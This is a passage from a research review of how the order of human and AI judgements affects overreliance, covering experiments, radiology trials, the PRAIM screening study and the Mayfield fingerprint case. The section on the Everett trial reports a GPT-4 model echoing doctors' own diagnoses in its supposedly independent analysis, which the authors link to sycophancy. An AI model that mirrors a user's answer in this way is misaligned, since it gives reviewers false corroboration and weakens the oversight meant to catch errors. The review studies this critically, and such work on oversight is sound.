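Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people make decisions from data, has said she finds research of this kind mildly disappointing. If people decide better when interrupted, she argues, the main finding is that they weren't paying attention. That is useful to know, but it gives little guidance for harder cases, in which people think carefully but start from a mistaken belief. She proposes using the interruption as a baseline, so that researchers first measure how much attention alone improves decisions and then test whether a more elaborate design improves them further. By this test, Buçinca and colleagues' experiment gives no clear sign that answering first helps more than a pause alone.

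*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks to find out when the extra thought is worth having. In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Everyone answered first, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise at each step. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after people saw the AI's answer. The explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49%, but made people more confident. Participants knew the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet they rejected much of its correct advice. More confident people were less likely to switch. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first caused the reluctance.

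In two more experiments, Cohen and colleagues showed the AI's answer from the start and varied what came with it. They chose questions so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten. One experiment used the visual puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each row below describes 20 people.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted the answer when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong |
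|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84% | 16% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 76% | 38% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 63% | 28% |
| Logic questions | Explanation by a language model | 89% | 48% |
| Logic questions | Explanation by an expert | 68% | 36% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55% | 35% |

For the puzzles, the differences between types of support could be due to chance. For the logic questions, the language model's explanations improved the results in both columns. People who read them got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 60% for the AI alone, a rare case in which people improved on the AI's accuracy. This is plausibly because readers can follow a written argument step by step and notice where it fails, while a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check. The result fits the effort account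 of overreliance, which implies that hiding an easily checked explanation until the reviewer has answered could be a mistake.

A possible compromise is to show only part of an explanation and let the reader work out the rest. That might keep people engaged, but it could also leave out the step where the AI's mistake is visible.

### Evidence without a verdict

In other designs, the AI supplies facts but never shows a recommendation, so the person has to reach a conclusion. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, compared this with a design in which people answer before seeing the recommendation. Their participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition fact came up three times, once to test what people already knew, once with the AI's help and once to see what they had learned.

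When 251 people saw a recommendation and an explanation together, they made better decisions than without help but showed no measurable learning. A second group of 268 answered first and then saw both, with the same result. A third group of 221 saw only the explanation, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and had to work out the answer themselves. They made better decisions and also remembered the fact later. A repeat with 300 people gave the same result.

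Gajos and Mamykina infer that people think harder about an explanation when they need it to reach an answer. If so, having to answer first may not make people engage with the AI's output afterward. Workers in Green and Chen's study did seem to learn from seeing the model's prediction after making their own, but they saw 40 similar cases, while participants in the nutrition experiments got the AI's help with each fact only once. The nutrition experiments also could not measure overreliance, because the simulated AI was always right, though participants had been warned that it might not be.

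Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the same idea with an AI that did make mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked online workers to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers.

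With a gap that large, a person who checks every sentence will mostly make the results worse. The researchers therefore used the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and gave people only the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of several workers was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide these sentences without help raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%.

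The team then tried ten kinds of assistance. When workers saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they followed it too often when it was wrong. Showing them only the search results and quotations helped them do better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. With this help, accuracy over the whole set reached 91.3%. This is probably the best result for any design that withholds the recommendation, and it partly answers Hullman. Human effort helped on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low, provided that people saw evidence instead of the AI's opinion.

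As the workers became better at fact-checking, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. It is also unclear how far the approach extends to other work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested combining human and AI judgements on a broader set of tasks and found a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the people right on 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have gained at most 8.9 percentage points.

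Seeing an AI's verdict can lead people to repeat its mistakes, even without an explanation. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI, a version of GPT-4, was right on 80% of the items. When it was wrong, people made the same mistake about 53% of the time without seeing its verdict and 71% of the time when they saw it. Adding the AI's written reasoning raised the rate to 77%. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's message made no clear difference.

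The published averages imply that the verdict also raised people's accuracy on the items where the AI was right, from about 76% to 83%. These items were four times as common as those where it was wrong, so overall accuracy rose slightly, from about 70% to 72%. Hiding the verdict would have prevented much of the overreliance in this experiment but made the final decisions a little worse.

Even when the verdict is hidden, the AI still selects or summarises what the reviewer reads. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this on 278 people who rated products for sale on Amazon. Participants read a product description, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and a few of the reviews themselves, in either order. The researchers had reversed the meaning of some summaries, for example by changing a camera's "fast" autofocus to slow.

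In one experiment, an AI summary moved people's attitude to a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the product's reviews, and by about 0.4 when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people leaned towards the reviews, and they rated the reviews as more helpful even where the summary had moved them more. The task had no right answer, so the experiment measured influence, not error. It still supports the rule that a reviewer should start from the raw case materials rather than an AI summary of them.

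### Crowdworkers, short tasks and frequent errors

Online experiments are good at isolating the effect of a design because the researchers know the right answers, decide when the AI will be wrong and assign people to designs at random. An office handling real claims can rarely do this. The AI in these experiments also has to be wrong often. If it were wrong 1% of the time, most people who answered 24 questions would never see a mistake, and the researchers couldn't measure whether they would have caught one.

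Which design gives better accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing raised accuracy on the first choice by 19 points when the AI was wrong and apparently lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If both effects stayed the same at other error rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only where the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, forcing would correct about 10 more errors per 1,000 decisions but add about 48 mistakes in cases the AI had got right. The 5-point loss is a rough inference and the true figure could be zero, in which case forcing would help at any error rate. People who rarely meet an error may also become less alert, and experiments in which the AI errs on every fourth question can't detect this. These studies therefore provide little evidence about the net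 effect in an office where the AI is usually right.

The planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Anyone who looked at the photograph could see the ingredient that the AI had missed, and Agudo and colleagues chose statements that pointed clearly to one verdict. A real mistake is more likely to involve a file that would also mislead a person. But the simplicity of the tasks makes the failures more striking, because people followed the AI, or at least lost confidence in their own answer, in cases they could resolve by themselves.

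Most of the sessions were short, with Buçinca and colleagues' taking about 15 minutes. Jain and colleagues saw the benefit drop as workers gained practice, which is a reason to be cautious about any result from a single session. Fifteen minutes is too short to show whether a compulsory first answer would become a habit that keeps people attentive or a step they complete without thinking.

In most of these tasks, people working alone were much less accurate than the AI, so their first judgements could add little. Reviewers with expertise might benefit more from evidence-first review, but experts can also trust themselves too much. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the trained tutors followed the AI's mistakes less often than the crowdworkers did but were still less accurate overall, because they overrode more of its correct verdicts.

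Crowdworkers also have little at stake. In the food experiment, they earned $2.50, and the best performer in each batch received another $3. More importantly, they have no particular reason to care which kind of mistake they make. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* raises the possibility that lay participants in its simulated medical task treated false alarms and missed cases as equally bad, which doctors usually don't. A design that prevented two false alarms but caused one missed cancer would improve a crowdworker's score, though a hospital would probably reject it.

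## Trials with doctors and other trained reviewers

Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors even though they have skills that the AI may lack and have to answer for their decisions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. With wrong ones, the least experienced got 20% right, the middle group 25%, and the very experienced 46%, down from the 82% mentioned at the start.

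Those percentages compare images with correct advice to those with incorrect advice. The radiologists saw advice on every image, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have got wrong without it.

### When the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how people performed without AI as well as with it. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice while cameras tracked their eyes. They read them first without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious regions. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

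On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. These were errors of omission, in which readers apparently took the lack of a mark to mean there was nothing to find. Their eyes also paused slightly less often on these images (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47), but this small change can hardly explain the whole fall.

The false alarms did less harm. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these cases alone and 39% with the AI, even though the AI had marked something in all of them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, which had marked three regions with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured them. Or readers may have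 become more reluctant to call women back for further tests in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared). The study can't rule this out because everyone read without the AI first.

Visible advice can also help. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 breast radiologists detected cancer more accurately and searched the images more efficiently when they could see an AI's output. The mix of cases probably explains much of the difference between this result and that of Taib and colleagues, who deliberately chose a set in which the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. The fall from 71% to 39% is therefore an estimate of what happens when the AI misses a cancer, and is weak evidence of the AI's effect on screening as a whole.

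Working alone, the readers found most of the cancers that the AI missed, and evidence-first review would have kept a record of those first readings. The benefit of this record depends on what doctors do with their first answer when the AI disagrees.

### First answers that hardly changed

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, and an AI the company was considering using. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight answered first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

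Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the evidence-first group. Both figures are high mainly because a dog rarely has more than a few of the 33 findings. Only 7% of findings were present, so always answering "absent" would have been right 93% of the time. The groups differed more on findings the AI had flagged, which AI-first radiologists marked as present 71% of the time and evidence-first radiologists 65%.

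The lower agreement with the AI helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right, as we would expect from both the independence and effort accounts. The figures are clearest for findings on which experts seldom disagree, because the reference answer, which is the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists, is most reliable for those findings.

| Findings with the most reliable reference answer | AI-first | Evidence-first |
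|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The AI was right on 94% of all findings. At that rate, if the percentages in the table held, evidence-first review would prevent about 2 mistakes per 1,000 findings and add about 19. Differences this small could be due to chance. Across all findings, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 91% and 90%.

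Order mattered mostly for non-critical findings. When the AI flagged one, AI-first radiologists marked it 76% of the time and evidence-first radiologists 65%. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into critical findings, which fits the effort account, but they made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

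The eight evidence-first radiologists almost never changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560, and those 70 were about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. They called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and were more likely to say it slowed them down. Reopening a finished case takes effort, and a form with 33 questions per image probably added to it.

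Evidence-first radiologists were also less likely to treat a disagreement with the AI as a reason for doubt. When they saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would want a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for AI-first radiologists. For critical findings, the rates were 9% and 22%. These rates are unreliable because some participants never asked for an opinion. If the pattern is real, an overseer can't count on reviewers to refer their own disagreements, and the software would have to do it.

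Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not take longer. This fits the earlier prediction that it would add little time for reviewers who already study the evidence.

### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), is the largest trial of review order with doctors. Seventy US physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the doctor's and comment on both. Other physicians scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

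The 27 doctors who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85% on average. The 43 who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The AI alone averaged 87%. The trial had no group that revised its answers without an AI, so some of the rise from 75% to 82% may have come from a second look at the case.

The three-point gap between the orders could be due to chance. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gap of ten points, and their estimate is compatible with anything from a lead of about 8 points for AI-first to a lead of about 2 for evidence-first. The AI-first group scored 9 points higher (plausible range 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the evidence-first doctors did revise their answers after seeing the AI's analysis, and their scores on these parts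 rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Evidence-first review took slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for AI-first review. Six of the evidence-first doctors did not always follow the instructions, for example pasting in the case without their own answer. Without those six, the evidence-first average was 723 seconds, about 15% longer than the AI-first average.

The trial also had a problem that could not have arisen in earlier experiments with image classifiers or simulated advice. Doctors in the evidence-first group pasted the case and their own answer into the chat together, so the model already had their answer as input when it was instructed to analyse the case before considering that answer. Everett and colleagues checked 29 of these cases and found that the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of them. In the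 AI-first group, where the model had no doctor's answer to copy, only 3% of its lists for the same patients included all three of those diagnoses. The corresponding figures for next steps were 52% and 24%.

The researchers connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may come from training that rewards answers people like. If a doctor had missed the right diagnosis, the model could repeat the mistake and appear to offer a second opinion. Their agreement would then be almost no evidence that the diagnosis was right, for the same reason that agreement is weak evidence in AI-first review.

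The two groups therefore differed in more than the order of review. The evidence-first doctors got a less independent opinion from the model, which also failed to display the comparison of the two analyses in about 10% of their cases. These faults may explain some of the AI-first group's lead, and a better-built system might reduce it.

The reviewer and the AI should each assess the case independently. A fairly simple fix is for the software to give the AI only the raw case materials, without the reviewer's answer. This trial found that instructing the model to ignore that answer is not enough.

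### Giving up a correct first answer

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from evidence-first review when the AI malfunctioned. Evidence-first review would be expected to help most in this case, since reviewers who have already formed a judgement can compare it with the bad advice. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using a recording and a visual display of each sound. Half saw the AI's classification first, and half answered before seeing it and could then revise.

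Every participant read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set its answers by hand to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last.

Final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the evidence-first group got 52% correct and the AI-first group 65%. Across all four blocks the groups were about equally accurate, which implies that the evidence-first group had been slightly ahead earlier. The change in the difference between the groups across blocks is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap in the last block is less certain because each group had 24 people and their scores varied widely.

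The doctors' skill had not declined, since the evidence-first group's initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. In every block after the first, these doctors were more accurate before they saw the AI's answer than after. So the method produced good initial judgements, but the doctors then gave some of them up, much as participants in Agudo and colleagues' study did with their verdicts on criminal cases.

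Their confidence began to drop before their trust in the AI did, although only the AI had got worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question themselves when they disagreed with the system. This would have been reasonable if the figure had still been true. By the same arithmetic as in the 1,000-case example, a doctor who is right 80% of the time should expect an AI that is right 96% of the time to be right in about 86% of their disagreements, but the AI in the study was right in none of the disagreements in the last block.

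The doctors could in principle have worked out that the 96% was out of date from how often they disagreed with the AI. A doctor who is right 80% of the time will disagree with an AI that is right 90% of the time in about a quarter of cases, and with one that is always wrong in 80%. But only six of the 48 participants, three in each group, mentioned a decline when asked general questions about the experiment. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 38% said that it had become less reliable. Nobody told them the right answers during the experiment, and doctors may not learn reliably from outcomes even when they get them. An overseer with a record of the doctors' first judgements would notice the decline more easily, because a rise in disagreements from a quarter to four-fifths is easy to spot across a whole department.

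In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the visual display from a different recording to give participants an extra warning that something was wrong. The lower score in that block could therefore be a response to the mismatch, the AI's errors or both. The stable first answers suggest that the mismatch did not make the sounds much harder to classify, but it may have made people less willing to stand by an answer, especially those who had to go through the mismatched recording again before their final decision. Tiredness could also have contributed, because everyone completed the blocks in the same order.

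These doctors were a poor safeguard by either of the two standards described earlier. In the first block, they were less accurate with the AI than the AI was alone, and in the later blocks they were less accurate than they had been without it.

### Plausible errors and heatmaps

Real AI mistakes are usually less extreme than those of an AI that is always wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which Pesapane and colleagues (2026) changed 30% of an AI's mammogram grades by a single category, making them wrong but believable. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations without the AI, again with it, and a third time with heatmaps showing which areas had most influenced its output. At least a month passed between readings.

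When the altered grade appeared first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they had already given their own grade, they switched from a correct grade towards the wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The difference of four cases is negligible. The comparison may even overstate the benefit of evidence-first review, because the first figure could include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway, while the second counts only correct grades they gave up.

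With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. This drop is much larger than the effect of order, and it fits the effort account, since a heatmap is quick to compare with the image. The result calls for caution because the heatmap readings always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every image twice. The researchers had also altered the grades, but presumably not the heatmaps, so the heatmap may have contradicted the grade in a way it would not if the AI itself had misread the image. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), Pesapane warns that a heatmap can also make a wrong assessment more convincing.

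More experienced radiologists were only somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice. When the radiologists saw the AI's grade without a heatmap, the least experienced pair followed wrong advice in 41.7% of AI-first cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. These figures are rough because each group had only two people.

Pesapane nevertheless advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring. The trial gives little evidence that this reduces errors, but it could still be good advice for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues point out that answering first may keep diagnostic skills from fading, which a short experiment cannot measure.

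### Second readers who were harder on the AI

Trained reviewers don't always defer to an AI more than to a person. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) replaced the first radiologist with an AI in half of the readings. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see the first reader's marks and accept them, dismiss them or add their own. In half of the cases, they knew whether the marks came from an AI or a colleague.

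When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Knowing the source of the first opinion also raised the correction rate, from 13.6% to 19.1%. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI had made more errors to begin with. The researchers had set it to catch about as many cancers as the radiologists did, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms. They estimate that in an ordinary screening population, having the AI read first would lead to 208 women per 1,000 being called back instead of 168.

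The higher correction rate may reflect distrust of the AI, or the AI's errors may have been easier to recognise. Second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's marks on large benign calcium deposits, but 21% of its marks on benign masses, which are presumably easier to mistake for cancer.

The published counts also show what the second reading did overall, with human and AI first readers combined. Each breast counts separately.

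| First reader's opinion | Number | What the second reader did |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 394 | Corrected 193 |
| Missed cancer | 52 | Found 20 |
| Correctly cleared | 998 | Added 55 false alarms |
| Correctly found cancer | 316 | Dismissed 13 |

The error detection rate was therefore 49% for false alarms and 38% for missed cancers. The extra scrutiny of the AI also came mainly from correcting its false alarms. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study likewise handled false alarms well and missed cancers badly. This may be because reviewers can check and reject a mark on the screen, but have no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer. If so, a first reading without the AI should be most valuable where the AI reports nothing. None of the trials of reading order was designed to test this.

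### Why the results differ

Two more experiments support showing the AI's answer first. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans, and 44 cardiology trainees and specialists read 20 heart traces. Both groups received simulated AI advice. AI-first review was more accurate than evidence-first review, and than either the people or the AI alone. Explanations made no difference or did harm, unlike the heatmaps in Pesapane and colleagues' study.

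| Study | Reviewers | How often the AI was wrong | Effect of order | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists | 6% of findings | Correct: 91% AI-first, 90% evidence-first | About 190 seconds in both |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 physicians | No planted errors; AI alone scored 87% | Score: 85% AI-first, 82% evidence-first | 631 seconds AI-first, 688 evidence-first |
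| Schlicker and colleagues | 30 doctors and 18 final-year students | 10%, 40%, 50%, then 100% | No overall difference; last block 65% correct AI-first, 52% evidence-first | – |
| Pesapane and colleagues, in AuntMinnieEurope | 6 breast radiologists | 30% of grades altered | Misled by wrong advice: 36% AI-first, 34% evidence-first | – |
| Cabitza and colleagues | 12 radiologists; 44 readers of heart traces | 20%; 30% | AI-first more accurate | – |

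None of these studies found that evidence-first review clearly improved final accuracy. Results were better in the online experiments, where Green and Chen found a small gain and Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing designs in general improved error detection.

One likely reason is that the AI was often better than the reviewers. Everett and colleagues' model scored 12 points higher than the doctors did alone, so anything that made the doctors follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The veterinary AI was also more accurate than the radiologists who used it. Cabitza and colleagues set their heart-trace AI to score 70% because similar readers had scored slightly lower in an earlier study. But this can't explain Schlicker and colleagues' result. Their doctors were better than the AI for most of the experiment, and evidence-first review still failed to help.

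Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial mostly measured how well doctors use good advice. The model did make some mistakes of its own, such as writing that a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F had a fever, which a doctor corrected. Pesapane and colleagues planted many errors that were hard to see, which tests overreliance better but doesn't show how often it would harm patients. If an AI were wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and reviewers accepted its errors at the rates in that study, about 18 errors would get through with AI-first review and 17 with evidence-first review.

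All of these trials were also small. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI. Pesapane and colleagues' counts are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 12 points for evidence-first review to a disadvantage of about 8, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same six people made all 360 decisions. The trials could easily have missed a modest benefit, but probably not one as large as the 19-point improvement in error detection in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment.

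The most important explanation for an overseer is that the trials stopped too early. In each, the person who gave the first answer also settled any disagreement with the AI, usually without new evidence. The veterinary radiologists nearly always kept their own answer, while the doctors listening to heart sounds gave theirs up too often. As in the earlier 1,000-case example, neither habit makes good use of a disagreement.

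None of these trials sent disagreements between the reviewer and the AI to another person, so the version of evidence-first review with the strongest theoretical case remains untested in this group of studies. Taib and colleagues' figures suggest how it might help. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, a typical reader found about ten alone and five or six with the AI on the screen. If a positive first reading had automatically triggered a referral, about ten of those cancers would have reached a second person. Many false alarms would have too, since the same readers wrongly marked most of the healthy cases that the AI had also wrongly marked. Many breast screening programmes already have two radiologists read the images independently and send the case to arbitration when they disagree.

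## Evidence-first review in working institutions

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, both attend a consensus conference on the case with a head radiologist. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), examined 12 screening sites that added a commercial AI to this routine. It covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists from July 2021 to February 2023. It was far larger than the trials of reading order and took place in normal practice, where about 6 women in 1,000 turned out to have cancer. Its main weakness is that the radiologists chose when to use the AI.

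### An alert that follows the first reading

Radiologists see the AI's output at two points. The first is AI-first review, in which the worklist tags a scan as "normal" before the radiologist opens it if the AI rates it highly unsuspicious. The second, called the safety net, is evidence-first. The radiologist reads the scan and enters a judgement. If the judgement is "unsuspicious" but the AI rates the scan highly suspicious, the software shows an alert and marks the region, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion. A radiologist who has already reported something suspicious gets no alert.

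| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI | 260,739 |
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Programme recalled the woman for more tests | 541 |
| Tests found cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. An accepted alert counted as a suspicious reading, so the scan went to the consensus conference, and about half of these women were soon recalled for more tests. Doctors found cancer in about 38% of these recalls, compared with about 15% of all recalls in the AI group.

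This comes close to the arrangement that the trials with doctors never tested, in which other people examine a disagreement between the reviewer and the AI. But when the radiologist rejected an alert, the review ended there unless the other reader had also seen something. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and the researchers did not yet know how many of those women had cancer. They planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

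Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. This is probably true of most but not all, because in 59% of the AI group's examinations only one of the two radiologists used the AI, and the other might have found the cancer independently.

The "normal" tag is harder to defend. Taib and colleagues' readers missed many more cancers when the AI had marked nothing, and the tag goes further by showing radiologists in advance that the AI found no problem. It appeared on 59% of the scans in the AI group. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert and 99 seconds on scans the AI rated highly suspicious.

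Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans that the AI classified as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. Those in the group without AI support found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. Automation bias would produce a gap like this, but the counts are small. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a scan tagged normal might also have switched to other software to look more closely, which could have moved that cancer into the group without AI support. Both groups sent about 5% of these scans to the consensus conference, so radiologists with the AI had not stopped questioning it. The researchers say the tag may reduce false alarms by exploiting automation bias.

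### How much the radiologists' choices matter

During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists read the tagged scans in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images at once. The researchers called the resulting selection bias severe and changed their analysis to account for which pair of radiologists had read each scan and whether the AI considered it normal. The new analysis gave most weight to pairs who used both kinds of software.

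| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the gain in detection and changed the recall rate from clearly higher to slightly lower. Tests with simulated data and a placebo comparison found no sign of remaining bias. Still, a result that depends this heavily on a statistical correction is weaker evidence than one from random assignment. The randomised MASAI trial also found more cancers with AI, though it tested a different workflow. Some of PRAIM's authors work for Vara, which makes the AI.

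Ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women. These early growths inside the milk ducts may never become dangerous, so some of the gain could be overdiagnosis.

PRAIM is good evidence that an AI can help when its alert comes after the radiologist's judgement. Even a perfect correction could not show whether an earlier alert would have done worse, because no group saw the alerts before reading the scan.

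### The Mayfield fingerprint

Fingerprint examiners moved towards an evidence-first order after a well-known misidentification. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people, and investigators found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. An FBI examiner marked seven features of the print and searched a database covering more than 47 million people, which returned 20 candidates. According to CounterPunch's *The FBI and the Myth of Fingerprints* (2006), the fourth was Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were on file from his US Army service. The examiner declared a match, and two colleagues agreed.

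The FBI arrested Mayfield that May. About two weeks later, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The FBI released Mayfield after 14 days in custody and apologised.

The US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's 2006 *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* attributes the error partly to the way computer fingerprint searches work. The computer picks the prints that most resemble the one from the crime scene, so a search of a huge database tends to find the innocent people whose prints are easiest to confuse with the culprit's. One expert, who had spent 14 years on the board that investigates complaints against certified examiners, recalled 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one of which had started with a candidate from a computer search. This suggests that examiners should be especially careful with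 such candidates, though it doesn't give an error rate, since nobody counted the searches that ended correctly.

Ten features of the Madrid print resembled features of Mayfield's. The examiner also relied on five others that had little or no support in the Madrid print when investigators looked at it by itself. The investigators called this circular reasoning because the examiner had used Mayfield's print to decide what the Madrid print showed.

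The examiner had marked seven features for the search, which recorded part of a first judgement, but reinterpreted five of them after seeing Mayfield's print. No rule at the time required examiners to complete their analysis before seeing a possible match, or discouraged such changes. The colleagues who checked the match already knew the first examiner's conclusion.

*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, describes the rules that followed. Examiners must finish and document their analysis of the crime-scene print before they see any known person's print. If they later rely on something that differs from that analysis, they must record it separately. In the riskiest cases, such as those that depend on a single print, another examiner repeats the work without knowing the first examiner's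 conclusion. In other cases, the second examiner knows that conclusion.

Some experimental evidence supports withholding the first examiner's judgment from the second. *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* reports that examiners were more likely to call a print unsuitable for identification if they knew that a colleague had done so. The effect was weaker among certified examiners. Knowing that a colleague had called the print suitable had no such effect.

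By 2011 the FBI laboratory said it had issued no fingerprint report with a known error since the Mayfield case. This is weak evidence that the new order of examination works, because an error becomes known only if someone discovers it, as the Spanish police did. Blind testing with prints of known origin would be a better measure. The FBI also changed its training, documentation and checking at about the same time, and there was no comparison laboratory that kept the old rules. The new order might not have prevented Mayfield's misidentification, because the ten genuine resemblances between the prints would have remained.

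### Limits on changing a first judgement

The FBI's rule is a specific case of linear sequential unmasking, which Dror, Thompson, Meissner and four other researchers proposed in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015). The examiner analyses the trace from the crime scene first, records the analysis with a confidence level for each judgement, and only then sees the suspect's sample. An earlier method, sequential unmasking, used the same order but let examiners change any part of their analysis afterwards as long as they documented the change. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it.

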